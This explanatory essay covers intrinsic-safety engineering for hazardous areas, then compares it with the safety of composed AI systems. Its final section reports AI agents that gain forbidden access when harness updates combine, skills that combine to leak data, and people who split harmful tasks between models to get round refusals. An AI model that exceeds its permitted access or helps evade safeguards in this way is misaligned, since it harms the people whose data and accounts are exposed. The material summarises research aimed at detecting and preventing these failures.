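| Power load | Leakage of 1 mA | 17.5 V, 380 mA, 5.32 W | 5 nF | 10 µH |
| Auxiliary device | Leakage of 50 µA | 17.5 V, 380 mA, 5.32 W | 5 nF | 200 nH |
| Communication only | 9 V, 112.5 mA, 254 mW | 17.5 V, 380 mA, 5.32 W | 5 nF | 10 µH |

The voltage, current and power limits are the same as FISCO's, and the two designs share the table for rectangular sources. Each kilometre of cable must have a resistance of 15 to 150 ohms, an inductance of 0.4 to 1 millihenry and a capacitance of 45 to 200 nanofarads. The cable may be up to 200 metres long if it carries power, or 1,000 metres if it carries only data. If the parts keep to these rules, the cable's inductance and capacitance do not affect safety, according to PROFIBUS Nutzerorganisation's *Installation Drawing* (2022), a model control drawing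 for manufacturers.

A port may contain a termination network, which stops the signal from reflecting, with up to 2.2 microfarads behind a resistor of at least 90 ohms. That maximum is 440 times the limit for Ci and would look dangerously high in an ordinary comparison, but PROFIBUS Nutzerorganisation tells manufacturers not to count it.

Manufacturers do not have to publish the entity parameters of a 2-WISE port. The label gives the port's type instead, such as "2-WISE power load". The designer checks that a power source feeds a power load, that there are no more than two auxiliary devices, and that the cable is suitable and short enough. The designer must still check the gas group, level of protection, temperature class and surrounding temperature, and the plant needs a descriptive system document. The least demanding gas group and level of protection among the ports apply to the whole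 loop.

A designer may also connect two communication-only ports if both devices have their own power supplies. Each port can then deliver up to 9 volts, giving the circuit two sources. Together they could deliver 225 milliamps at 9 volts in parallel, or 112.5 milliamps at 18 volts in series. Both combinations are well within the limits in the hydrogen table for linear sources. Two ia ports in a 2-WISE system keep level ia, whereas a designer who combined two ordinary ia sources by calculation could claim only level ib. The difference is presumably because the IEC specified both 2-WISE sources in advance and could allow for their effect on each other.

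A communication-only port must never be connected to a power source, but the IEC requires it to withstand the source's full output in case an electrician connects the two by mistake.

The IEC has since extended the idea of fixed port types to Ethernet-APL. Its *Industrial networks* (2026) defines port profiles with set limits for voltage, current, power, capacitance, inductance and cable length.

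The hydrogen plant could not simply replace its loop with 2-WISE, because the transmitter is 300 metres from the control room and the limit for a powered cable is 200 metres. The plant could put a network switch closer to the tank, or give the transmitter its own power supply and use the cable only for data. Otherwise it would have to keep the barrier and the five comparisons, which allow 390 metres.

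## What can make an approved loop unsafe later?

The five comparisons show that the hydrogen loop is safe as designed, but they do not cover the barrier's earth wire, the voltage behind the barrier, the circuits nearby or the work technicians do over the following years. Any of these can make the loop dangerous even though the calculation is still correct. The operators may not notice, because the transmitter can keep reporting the right pressure. IEC warns in its inspection standard, IEC 60079-17, that an installation that works properly may still have lost its explosion protection.

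### The barrier's earth connection

A Zener barrier relies on a wire to carry fault current to earth, and neither certificate can guarantee the condition of that wire. If the wire corrodes through and mains voltage later reaches the barrier, the diodes still hold the two field wires within 28 volts of each other, but both wires can rise to mains voltage relative to the steel of the tank.

In the simplest arrangement, the return wire from the transmitter connects directly to the barrier's earth terminal. If damaged insulation lets that wire touch the tank, the fault current flows through the fuse and diodes into the steel without passing through the 300-ohm resistor. The fuse will blow, but the spark may already have ignited the gas.

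A poor earth connection is dangerous too. Where installation rules limit the resistance between the barrier's earth terminal and the main earth point of the power supply, the limit is usually 1 ohm. With a 10-ohm fuse and a mains peak of 354 volts, the diodes drop 28 volts and the remaining 326 or so appear across the fuse and the earth connection. Until the fuse opens, a 1-ohm connection raises the earth terminal by about 30 volts, and a 10-ohm connection raises it by more than 160.

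Maintenance, like corrosion, can remove the earth. Many barriers often share one earth bar, so a technician who disconnects it to take a measurement removes the protection from every loop on the bar. IEC therefore forbids removing a barrier's earth while the hazardous-area circuits are connected, unless there is a second earth wire, which lets the technician disconnect one wire at a time to check its resistance. Most galvanic isolators do not have this problem.

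### Too much voltage behind the barrier

A new controller or power supply can raise the voltage behind the barrier above Um. If an electrician connects a barrier rated for 250 volts to equipment with a 400-volt supply, the peak voltage is 566 volts. Through the same 10-ohm fuse, that voltage drives 57 amps into diodes that the manufacturer has shown can survive 35. The fuse may also be unable to interrupt the current. If the diodes fail open before the fuse does, nothing limits the voltage reaching the field.

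Some limits are much easier to exceed. A technician who plugs a 24-volt device into a data port limited to 6 volts exceeds the limit without going near the field wiring.

Power supplies other than the mains can also cause concern. *Intrinsically safe electrical equipment for use with diesel powered plant* (2018), from the NSW Resources Regulator, the mine safety regulator for New South Wales, Australia, follows up a June 2017 warning about intrinsically safe equipment powered by alternators on diesel machines in coal mines.

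### Contact with other circuits

Energy can also enter the loop after the barrier, where nothing limits it. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, it can come from outside through contact with another circuit, for instance because of damage, or through electromagnetic coupling from a nearby cable.

Separation rules deal with the first route. In a junction box, terminals for intrinsically safe wiring must be at least 50 millimetres from terminals for ordinary wiring, unless a partition divides them. A few millimetres of air would insulate 250 volts, so most of that distance is there to keep a wire that comes loose from one terminal from reaching another.

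An apprentice connecting lights at a coal face in New South Wales received a shock of at least 95 volts from terminals in an intrinsically safe junction box, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Electric shock from longwall lighting system*. The supply used 110-volt cables. If 95 volts reached the hydrogen loop, its 65 nanofarads of capacitance would store about 290 microjoules, more than eleven times as much as at 28 volts.

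Two intrinsically safe circuits can also endanger each other, because their currents or voltages may add if they touch. The bare terminals of separate intrinsically safe circuits must therefore be at least 6 millimetres apart. MSHA's alert *Electrical Connectors and Junction Boxes Must Maintain Proper Internal Separation* reports that a connector on a Caterpillar mobile bridge carrier, a machine that moves coal, broke the spacing rules. A single cable carried several intrinsically safe circuits, and the connector's pins were too close together.

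Inside a shared cable, only the insulation on each wire keeps the circuits apart. The installation standard lets the designer ignore faults between them if each circuit has its own screen, or if the cable is fixed in place, well protected from damage and carries no circuit above 60 volts. Otherwise, the designer has to assume up to two short circuits between wires and up to four breaks at the same time. Moving a protected cable to an exposed route may therefore invalidate the original calculation, even if nothing changes at either end of the loop.

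Spare wires can cause a similar problem. Years after installation, a technician may use one for a new instrument and put a second source in a cable that the designer assessed with only one. When a plant permanently removes an instrument but leaves its cable, IEC wants the plant to terminate the wires properly, or to earth them at one end and insulate them securely at the other, not with sticky tape alone.

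### Replacements, repairs and a different gas

A replacement transmitter may have the same range, connections and signal as the old one but different limits. If its inductance is high enough to trigger the 50% rule, the hydrogen loop's existing 300-metre cable becomes too long, even though the new transmitter works normally.

Mines have made this kind of mistake with power supplies. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Intrinsically safe power supplies* concerns supplies whose approvals limit the capacitance and inductance of the connected circuit. The regulator said tests had confirmed that a circuit exceeding those limits could ignite gas, and it told mines to review every intrinsically safe circuit they had installed. It also told them to ask the manufacturers whether a circuit at the approved limits would pass a spark test.

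Repairs are harder to check because the label stays the same. Suppose a transmitter relies on a 1,000-ohm resistor to reduce the effective capacitance of a one-microfarad capacitor to 27 nanofarads. If a repairer mistakenly fits a 100-ohm resistor, whose markings may differ by one coloured band, the effective capacitance rises to 219 nanofarads, far above the barrier's limit. A resistor of the right value but the wrong type would also be a problem, because the assessor could no longer rule out a short circuit inside it.

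IEC says that an altered circuit board is difficult to spot. It suggests looking for solder of a different quality and keeping photographs of the original boards, with a list of the components that safety depends on. Even without a repair, dirt and water can do similar damage by bridging the gaps between conductors. The Energy Institute's *Investigation into the ignition risks due to the ageing effects* (2020) lists corrosion and water getting in through poor seals among the main ways explosion-protected equipment degrades.

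Technicians may work on an intrinsically safe loop with the power on, but a test meter's battery adds another power source to the circuit. An insulation tester applies about 500 volts, roughly eighteen times the barrier's maximum voltage. IEC therefore allows only test instruments that the documents specify or that leave the loop's safety unaffected, and insulation testers must have specific approval for such circuits.

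The loop can also become unsafe even if nobody touches it. A one-kilometre cable and the original transmitter have a total capacitance of 205 nanofarads, well within the barrier's limit of 650 nanofarads in ethylene. If the plant later handles hydrogen in the same area, the limit falls to 83 nanofarads, and the loop exceeds it. The designer has to repeat the check whenever the gas or the zone changes, or when somebody moves the equipment.

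### What inspectors look for

IEC's 2013 inspection standard defines three grades of inspection. A visual inspection finds defects that anyone can see without tools or a ladder, such as a missing bolt. A close inspection also finds loose bolts and similar faults, usually without opening the equipment. For a detailed inspection, the inspector opens the enclosure and uses test equipment where necessary. The grades differ greatly in how many of the loop's conditions they cover:

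| Check | Visual | Close | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier is an approved type and securely earthed where required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installed equipment matches the documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voltage behind the barrier is within Um | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cables match the documents | No | No | Yes |
| Earth connections are electrically sound | No | No | Yes |
| Intrinsically safe and ordinary circuits are separate | No | No | Yes |
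| Circuit boards are clean and undamaged | No | No | Yes |

Every loop gets a detailed inspection before it enters service. The operator then inspects it at least every three years, unless the operator takes expert advice or relies on skilled staff who visit the equipment often. In IEC's typical procedure, good results can justify a longer interval and a less thorough grade of inspection. Equipment that cannot ignite gas in normal operation, which includes intrinsically safe equipment, may then need only a visual inspection, with detailed inspections of a sample.

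Inspecting only a sample saves a lot of work, but it is better at finding gradual deterioration than isolated mistakes. The IEC says that samples should not be expected to reveal random faults such as loose connections. If one loop in a plant has the wrong transmitter, a detailed inspection of a tenth of the loops has a one-in-ten chance of including it.

Inspection also depends on accurate records. The plant must keep an up-to-date file of the area classification, each item's location and certificate, the cable's details, earlier inspection results and any modifications. Before anyone fits a replacement transmitter, the plant should repeat the five comparisons and amend the descriptive system document. Otherwise, the next inspector will either report a harmless mismatch or, worse, correct the drawing to match an unsafe loop.

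Digital instruments make part of this easier. If the control system regularly reads a transmitter's serial number, IEC says nobody has to read its label periodically. The serial number confirms which transmitter is installed, but it would not reveal a wrong resistor inside it.

IEC replaced the 2013 edition in 2023. The new edition's table of contents still lists separate clauses on documentation, labelling, unauthorised modifications and associated apparatus for intrinsic safety. Neither edition applies to underground mines, which have their own rules and supply much of the published evidence.

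### Evidence from the field

Inspectors often find defects in explosion-protected equipment, but the published figures seldom separate intrinsic safety from other methods. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Planned Inspection Program* (2022) covers inspections of electrical fire and explosion risks at 15 underground coal mines between July 2020 and June 2021. Inspectors issued 52 notices to 12 of the mines. Common problems included overdue maintenance and working practices that differed from the mine's own plan. Several mines also had heavily corroded earth connections at their entrances and switchyards, but these connections were not on barriers.

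In a later campaign at surface and underground coal mines, the NSW Resources Regulator recorded 34 findings. Hazardous-area management was the largest category, with 11 findings, nine of them breaches of the law. Again, the total does not show how many involved an intrinsically safe loop.

Offshore inspectors have reported similar defects without giving rates. NOPSA's *Hazardous Area Electrical Equipment*, an alert from Australia's former offshore safety regulator, lists equipment with the wrong rating for its zone, corroded instruments, live wires without proper terminations, poor registers and expired certificates. Age and neglect cannot explain all of these defects. Most of the problems in the alert were on ageing facilities, but some newer ones also had unsuitable equipment. The regulator's successor found the same fault on a platform that had not yet started production, according to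 Hart Energy's *Australia regulator finds safety problems Inpex offshore gas platform*.

The closest evidence comes from Germany. *Aktuelle Erfahrungen aus der Prüfung von Anlagen in explosionsgefährdeten Bereichen* (2025), a talk for qualified inspectors by the engineering consultancy weyer gruppe, lists faulty installation of intrinsically safe equipment among the main types of defect the firm's inspectors find. It gives no counts.

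New products can be defective too, which matters because the comparison assumes that a product matches its certificate. *Synthèse de la surveillance du marché français des matériels ATEX 2020-2023* (2026) describes checks by Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks, on 55 explosion-protected products, including safety barriers. Only six complied fully with European law. Eighteen had major faults, and 16 of those had certificates and came from factories that approved bodies had audited. Ineris concluded that a third of the products were a safety risk in explosive gas.

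Ineris deliberately chose products it had reason to suspect, so this does not mean that a third of the products on the market are dangerous. Barriers may also have done better than average, because the 2021 batch that included them failed 3 of its 48 tests, compared with 28 of 180 over the four years. But that batch also contained motors and level detectors, and Ineris gives no separate result for barriers. The instruction manuals were worse than the hardware, with 51% breaking the rules, and a designer may rely on the manual for limits or special conditions.

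Explosions traced to a wrongly matched or altered intrinsically safe loop are hard to find in the published record. The British safety regulator HSE published *Inspection and maintenance of explosion protected (Ex) electrical equipment in hazardous areas* (2011) after incidents in which light fittings overheated, melted or exploded internally. The German database that weyer gruppe cite has 949 reportable industrial incidents with a stated cause from 1980 to August 2023. It attributes 31% to technical faults and 26% to human error, but these categories are too broad to identify a mismatched loop.

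The lack of known explosions is weak evidence that plants match and maintain their loops correctly. An unsafe loop causes an explosion only if it produces a spark or hot component while gas is present. Suppose a thousand loops are unsafe, each has one wiring fault every ten years, and gas surrounds each for ten hours a year. These loops would have a hundred wiring faults a year, but a fault would coincide with gas only about once every nine years, and even then the gas might not ignite. An explosion can also destroy the evidence of its cause.

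The method's good record therefore suggests only that intrinsic safety, together with ventilation, gas detection and generous safety factors, rarely leads to disaster. It does not show how often the comparison or the later maintenance goes wrong. A regulator could estimate the rate of mismatches by choosing 300 loops at random, opening them up and repeating the comparisons with what is installed. If all 300 passed, the true rate would very probably be below 1%.

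## Why can safety be inferred from so few numbers?

The designer of the hydrogen loop approved it using ten numbers from two certificates and two more for the cable. These numbers are enough because each certificate is a conditional guarantee, and comparing the numbers checks that each side meets the other's conditions. The numbers don't need to show how the transmitter measures pressure, which controller the plant uses, or what might break in either.

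Computer scientists call a conditional guarantee of this kind an assume-guarantee contract. It states what a component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Written this way, the two certificates are:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | At most Um on the safe side, a sound earth, no other source in the field circuit, and at most Co and Lo in the cable and transmitter | An output of at most Uo, Io and Po, and no ignition from sparks in the field wiring |
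| Transmitter | An input of at most Ui, Ii and Pi | No ignition from its own sparks or hot surfaces, at most Ci and Li at its terminals, and no energy source of its own |

### Why the argument is not circular

The barrier's and transmitter's guarantees each depend on the other device. Two such guarantees can both hold even when the system fails. For example, if two drivers each agree to stay in their own lane as long as the other does, and both swerve at once, neither has broken the agreement. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) identifies circular reasoning as the main issue in early work on formal contracts, around 1990.

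The loop avoids the problem because the barrier's electrical limits do not depend on the transmitter. The barrier behaves like a source of at most 28 volts behind 300 ohms, so *U* = *Uo* − *IR*. If the load only consumes energy, neither the voltage nor the current can be negative, so the voltage cannot exceed Uo and the current cannot exceed Uo/R, which is Io. Po is the most power the barrier can deliver at any current. The limits set by the open-circuit voltage and the short-circuit current therefore apply whether the transmitter is working or broken, or the cable is crushed.

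The rest follows in order:

1. The barrier delivers at most Uo, Io and Po to any load that has no energy source of its own.
2. These values are within Ui, Ii and Pi, so the transmitter's certificate applies. The transmitter cannot ignite the gas, and its capacitance and inductance are at most Ci and Li.
3. With the cable added, the totals are within Co and Lo, so a spark in the field wiring cannot ignite the gas either.

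No step relies on a later one. The order matters because Ci may depend on a resistor inside the transmitter, which stays intact only if the power does not exceed Pi. If the barrier also relied on the transmitter to limit the barrier's voltage, the argument would be circular.

Stored energy complicates the first step a little. A transmitter without a battery cannot create energy, but its capacitors and coils can release energy they stored earlier. When someone switches on a source with very little resistance, the cable's inductance and the transmitter's capacitance can make the voltage overshoot, in theory to almost twice Uo. In the hydrogen loop, an overshoot would require a resistance below about 140 ohms, and the barrier has 300. The apparatus standard allows values to exceed the stated limits briefly, so the argument is exact for steady values and relies on separate rules for very short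 peaks.

### Compatibility and refinement

Contract theory grew out of software engineering and the verification of computer systems, but its practical appeal is to companies that build products from other companies' parts. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2008 survey in which 63% of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late, compared with about 30% of architecture tasks. It attributes many failures to incomplete descriptions of how a supplier's part will be used, which may omit, for example, how the part can fail or what it shares with other parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for vehicles and robots that use large AI models.

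In the theory, a contract pairs the set of environments in which a component may be used with the set of components that satisfy the contract. The environment is everything else that interacts with the component. In an example from *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), the environment of a car's motor is the other parts of the car that interact with it. The transmitter's environment is mainly the barrier and the cable.

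Two contracts are compatible if there is at least one environment in which the components can work together without violating either one's assumptions. If the contracts have assumptions *A*₁ and *A*₂ and guarantees *G*₁ and *G*₂, the combination's assumption is the largest set *A* for which

*A* ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *A* ∩ *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂

The outside world and one component's guarantee must together satisfy the other component's assumption. Any part of the assumption that the guarantee does not cover becomes a condition on the outside world.

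*Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* (Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2002) describes a counter that controls an adding circuit. The adder must never receive two zeros on its control wires, but the counter eventually produces them unless it is reset. The two are still compatible because they work together if something outside them resets the counter in time. An algorithm derives that condition.

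The hydrogen loop has the same kind of condition. The barrier and transmitter are safe together with any cable of up to 78 nanofarads, provided the inductance is also within its limit. A transmitter with a Ci of 90 nanofarads would be incompatible with this barrier in hydrogen, however short the cable. The designer can work out both results before choosing a cable. De Alfaro and Henzinger (2005), in *Interface-based design*, call this incremental design, which means checking part of a system before knowing the rest.

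Refinement describes when one component can safely replace another. One contract refines another if it allows every environment the other allows and permits only components that the other also permits. The replacement must therefore accept everything the original accepted and do only what the original was allowed to do.

A replacement transmitter therefore refines the original if its Ui, Ii and Pi are equal or higher and its Ci and Li are equal or lower. For any loop in which the original passed,

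*Uo* ≤ *Ui* (old) ≤ *Ui* (new)

*Ci* (new) + *Cc* ≤ *Ci* (old) + *Cc* ≤ *Co*

The same reasoning covers current, power and inductance. The replacement cannot trigger the 50% rule for mixed capacitance and inductance if the original did not, because neither total has risen. If its gas group, level of protection, temperature class and special conditions are no more restrictive than the original's, the plant can fit it in every such loop without repeating the arithmetic. The plant still has to update the records and check that the instrument works.

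One component refines another if it accepts at least the same inputs and produces no additional outputs. Replacing a transmitter that has a Pi of 0.9 watts with one rated at 0.6 watts breaks this rule, and the new transmitter fails with the 0.65-watt barrier, although its lower rating may look more cautious. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that many older definitions of refinement mistakenly let a replacement accept fewer inputs than the original, so a system that worked before the change could lock up after it.

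One barrier can safely replace another in any loop with a single source if its output limits are no higher and its Co and Lo are no lower. The 330-ohm barrier can replace the 300-ohm one because its Io and Po are lower, its Co is the same, and its Lo is higher, at about 4.9 millihenries instead of 4.1.

Compatible components stay compatible when their suppliers refine them separately, a property that de Alfaro and Henzinger call independent implementability. The makers of the barrier and the transmitter can therefore redesign their products at the same time without consulting each other. Refinement is sufficient for compatibility but not necessary. A transmitter with a Ui of 28 volts doesn't refine one with a Ui of 30 volts, but it still passes in the hydrogen loop, although the designer has to repeat the check.

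A device can also have several sets of limits, like the surge protector with one set for ordinary circuits and another for FISCO circuits. The designer cannot combine the highest values from different sets, because no laboratory has assessed the device with that combination.

### What has to be true

The logic holds for any pair of contracts. Whether the loop is really safe depends on whether the contracts describe the danger correctly, and that requires six premises about electricity and gas:

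1. The ways to cause harm are few and known.
2. Harm depends on quantities that a laboratory can measure.
3. A smaller quantity is never more dangerous than a larger one.
4. The parts affect each other only through their terminals.
5. The limits hold under faults, whatever the cause.
6. There is a tested rule for combining the quantities.

Intrinsic safety deals with sparks and heat, but an instrument can also ignite gas through radio waves, ultrasound, laser light or static electricity on a plastic case. IEC therefore limits these in its general standard for explosion-protected equipment. The catalytic gas sensors that IEC excluded from intrinsic safety in hydrogen met all these limits.

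The ignition data behind the limits are valid only under certain conditions. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of the apparatus standard allows laboratories to use the data for equipment between −60 and 100 °C, and covers air pressures from 60 to 110 kilopascals. Extra oxygen makes hydrogen easier to ignite, so an ordinary certificate doesn't show that equipment is safe inside an oxygen-enriched vessel. The data can also be incomplete. Tests showed that some lithium cells can ignite gas when shorted, and the 2023 edition added a requirement to consider this risk for single cells below 4.5 volts that can deliver a high current.

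A device can be less safe at a lower voltage. Suppose a transmitter contains a voltage converter that always draws 0.3 watts. It takes 11 milliamps at 28 volts and 30 milliamps at 10 volts, so a 100-ohm resistor in series with it produces almost eight times as much heat at the lower voltage. A certificate with a Ui of 30 volts covers 10 volts only because the laboratory has to consider every value up to the limit.

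Parts can interact in ways that bypass their terminals, so the plant has to be designed to prevent this. A hot pipe can warm the transmitter, and a damaged cable can bring in current from another circuit. Temperature limits and separation distances control these effects, and the comparison is valid only if they are in place. The barrier's certificate is also valid only if the barrier is the only source. Chakrabarti and colleagues use a similar condition for a computer bus, which is a set of wires that several components share. Only one component may write to the bus at a time.

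The assessor counts faults without asking what caused them. A resistor that fails open has the same effect on the circuit whether corrosion, vibration or a manufacturing defect broke it. If one failure causes others, the whole chain counts as one fault. Each fault also stays the same throughout an assessment, so the assessor doesn't have to consider a component that alternates between a short and an open circuit. The guarantee holds regardless of the cause only if the cause produces no more faults than the level of protection allows, and only the kinds that the assessor considered. Water on a circuit board or a careless repair could produce too many faults.

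The rule for combining quantities has the weakest record of the six. Adding two capacitances is straightforward, but circuits with both capacitance and inductance, or with several sources, could be unsafe even when every published limit was correct. Contract theory takes the guarantees as given, so only spark tests on combinations could reveal this.

### Why nobody needs to know what the device is for

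The six premises don't involve pressure measurement, so replacing a pressure transmitter with a gas analyser that has the same limits doesn't change the safety argument. The controller behind the barrier can also run any program. The laboratories find limits on everything the equipment could do, rather than predicting what it will do. Those limits cover the case where one faulty chip turns all the equipment's power into heat.

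Safety can be inferred from so few numbers because the harm to be prevented, ignition, is the same for every device. Hydrogen ignites under the same electrical conditions whether the spark comes from a thermometer or a valve. It also helps that a circuit with no energy in it cannot ignite anything. A blown fuse ends the measurement, but it is safe, so the barrier can cut the power whether or not the transmitter needs it.

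Inferring safety from so few numbers often means being more cautious than necessary. A transmitter that normally uses a tenth of a watt still has to be safe with all the power its barrier can deliver. The safety contract also doesn't establish whether the loop works. Contract theorists therefore write separate contracts for different "viewpoints", such as safety, function and timing, and require a component to satisfy all of them. Checking that the transmitter gets at least 12 volts belongs to the functional viewpoint. Losing the pressure reading may be dangerous for the plant, but that danger needs a separate analysis.

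### Power-i: limiting the time instead

The energy in a spark depends on its power and how long it lasts. A spark that absorbs 2 watts receives 20 microjoules in 10 microseconds but 2,000 in a millisecond. Power-i, which the IEC published as a technical specification in 2015, limits how long sparks last so that it can supply more power than ordinary intrinsic safety allows. Its voltage and current may exceed the values in the ignition tables because the source detects a spark as it begins and cuts the current before the spark can ignite the gas.

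When two wires touch or a wire breaks, the current changes abruptly. Detectors in the source respond to the change, and a logic circuit operates an electronic switch. Within 20 microseconds of the signal's arrival, the current must be no more than 75% of what the ordinary standard permits at that voltage, and it must then fall to 50% or less. At 28 volts in hydrogen, where the table permits 120 milliamps, those limits would be 90 and 60 milliamps.

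This weakens the separation between the parts. An ordinary barrier limits its output whatever is connected to it, but a Power-i source can fail to detect a spark if a field device hides the signal. For example, a large capacitor at the device's terminals could feed the spark, leaving the current from the source almost unchanged. Cable length also matters, because the signal takes about 1.5 microseconds to travel 300 metres. The IEC therefore states that designers have to consider Power-i as a system.

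Manufacturers can still have Power-i parts assessed separately, but the limits are different. Laboratories measure how much each device and cable weakens the spark signal, how sensitive the source is, and how quickly it responds. The designer uses these measurements instead of Ci and Li. Only one active source is allowed, and field devices may feed back no more than 50 microamps.

The specification excludes level of protection ia and any circuit controlled by software. Its scope gives no reasons, but the apparatus standard suggests them. That standard first permitted transistor current limiting at level ia in its 2023 edition, so in 2015 a protection that relied on an electronic switch did not fit that level. The 2023 change removed this formal obstacle but left a practical one. An ia source would have to detect every spark and switch off in time with any two faults in its detectors, logic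 and switch, whereas a resistor limits the current without detecting anything.

Excluding software is consistent with the ordinary standard, under which the assessor assumes that any programmable chip has failed. An assessor can list the ways a resistor or diode can fail and add a spare diode for each permitted fault. But a programming error may appear only with a particular sequence of inputs, and three chips running the same program would all fail in the same way. Designing for a set number of faults doesn't protect against such an error, so the standards exclude software from the part of the circuit that has to prevent ignition.

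## Do safety assessments of separate AI components add up?

A system that combines a language model, a search tool and a payment service may be unsafe even if each supplier tested its own product and found it safe. In some experiments, however, combined systems were safer than their parts. The published failures have three main causes: capabilities that combine, instructions that pass from one component to another inside data, and behaviour that changes with context. Only the first has a close counterpart in an intrinsically safe loop.

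### A proof with three capabilities

Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together if each supplies something the other lacks. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this formally for agents, which are programs that act by using tools and are usually built on a language model.

Spera describes a system by its capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule lists the capabilities a system needs to gain another one. For example, a travel assistant that can book flights, book hotels and sell insurance can also offer a discounted package, which none of the three allows by itself. A system's closure is the set of capabilities it starts with and all those it can gain by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. The system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

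The smallest unsafe combination needs three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u1 and u2 together produce f. For instance, u1 might be reading private files, u2 sending messages to outsiders, and f leaking the files.

| System | Starts with | Closure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | u1 | u1 | Safe |
| Second agent | u2 | u2 | Safe |
| Both agents | u1, u2 | u1, u2, f | Unsafe |

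Spera writes that models based on pairs of capabilities cannot detect this failure. In their diagrams, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to give the second. An arrow from u1 to f would wrongly make the first agent unsafe on its own, but without any arrow to f, the two agents would wrongly look safe together. No arrangement of such arrows can describe a rule that requires two capabilities at once.

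A test of the two agents together would catch the failure, but testing every pair would still miss a harm that takes at least three agents to produce. If f requires u1, u2 and u3, and three agents have one each, every agent and every pair passes, but the three together reach f. Rules with only two requirements can have the same effect when the result of one is a requirement of another, for example if u1 and u2 give a harmless capability x, and x and u3 give f. A builder with 20 components would need 190 tests to cover every pair and another 1,140 to cover every group of three.

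### What the proof leaves open

Spera concludes that a system built from separately checked components has no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can infer a system's safety from the verdicts on its parts alone. The same is true in intrinsic safety, where two barriers that are each safe in hydrogen could ignite it when connected in parallel. Designers can predict this from the currents given on the certificates, because currents in parallel add, but they could not predict it from the word "safe" alone.

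Spera gives a comparable rule for capabilities. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that reaches something forbidden but would not if any one of them were removed. In the example, u1 and u2 form such a set. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. Suppliers would therefore have to publish lists of capabilities instead of safety verdicts, and the builder would pool the lists and check them for unsafe sets.

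Finding every minimal unsafe set could take a very long time, because the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. A builder checking one system doesn't need them all, because computing the closure of the pooled capabilities gives the same answer. Spera's algorithm does this in time roughly proportional to the size of the rulebook.

Spera's framework gives the right answer only if the suppliers list every relevant capability and someone writes down every rule that leads to harm. Writing the rules is the hard part. A missing rule makes an unsafe system look safe, as happened with circuits that contain both capacitance and inductance. The framework also assumes that adding a capability never makes a system safer, which some experiments on AI systems contradict.

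Spera also found rules with several requirements in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public collections. Most of these rules are presumably as harmless as the one for the discounted package, so the figure does not measure how often a combination is dangerous. Spera planned to test two more collections but reports no results for them.

### Capabilities that combine

The early evidence concerned people who deliberately combine models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that testing models for misuse one at a time is inadequate. A capable model may be safe because it refuses harmful requests, and a weaker one because it can't do much harm. A person can split up a task, giving the difficult but harmless parts to the capable model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one. The combination succeeded far more often than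 either model alone.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangerous combinations of agent skills, which are add-ons that contain instructions and often programs. It traces the problem to earlier work in computer security, where McCullough had shown that two systems can each prevent secret inputs from affecting what outsiders see, but lose that property when connected.

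Wang and colleagues downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry and scanned each one for eight capabilities, such as reading files, using passwords and sending data over the network. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, which together make it possible to leak the files.

The scanner cleared 651 skills individually, but 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs they form matched at least one forbidden combination. A human reviewer, assisted by two language models, checked 200 of the matches, and the results imply that about 18% of all matches are real risks. If a pair's matches tend to be right or wrong together, roughly 4% of the pairs, or about 8,600 in one registry, are dangerous.

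A list of capabilities shows what an agent could do, which may differ from what it will do. Wang and colleagues asked six models to fetch and run an untrusted program, and varied only the skills installed. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials with a pair of skills that supplied the necessary capabilities, compared with 12 with an unrelated pair and 17 with no skills. The dangerous combination did not make the models more willing. Having skills installed may have made them more cautious, though 18 trials are too few to be sure.

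A registry that assumed the worst, as electrical assessors do, would reject more than a fifth of the pairs, most of them needlessly.

Tests of pairs miss some failures in practice as well as in theory. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own harness, the software around a model that holds its memory, instructions, skills and tools. In its example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts on a list, and another adds an account to the list. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

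These experiments involved no attacker. For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the same request with the original agent, with each update alone and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and unsafe with both updates. For groups of three, the agent had to be safe in all seven cases with fewer than three updates and unsafe with all three.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Unsafe pairs | Groups of three tested | Unsafe groups |
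|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | None | None |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The rates differ too much to give a general failure rate, and 2 failures in 11 pairs is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. The 18 unsafe groups of three matter more than these rates, because every update in those groups had passed on its own and so had every pair.

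Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent with ten memories, ten sets of instructions and ten tools has 300 pairs of components of different types and 1,000 combinations with one of each type. One more tool adds 120 combinations, whereas one more transmitter on the market needs only one more evaluation. Zhang and colleagues instead monitor the running agent and check only the combinations that an action uses. Their method reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% and checked between a fifth and a third of the actions. But it examines the assembled agent rather than inferring safety from the parts.

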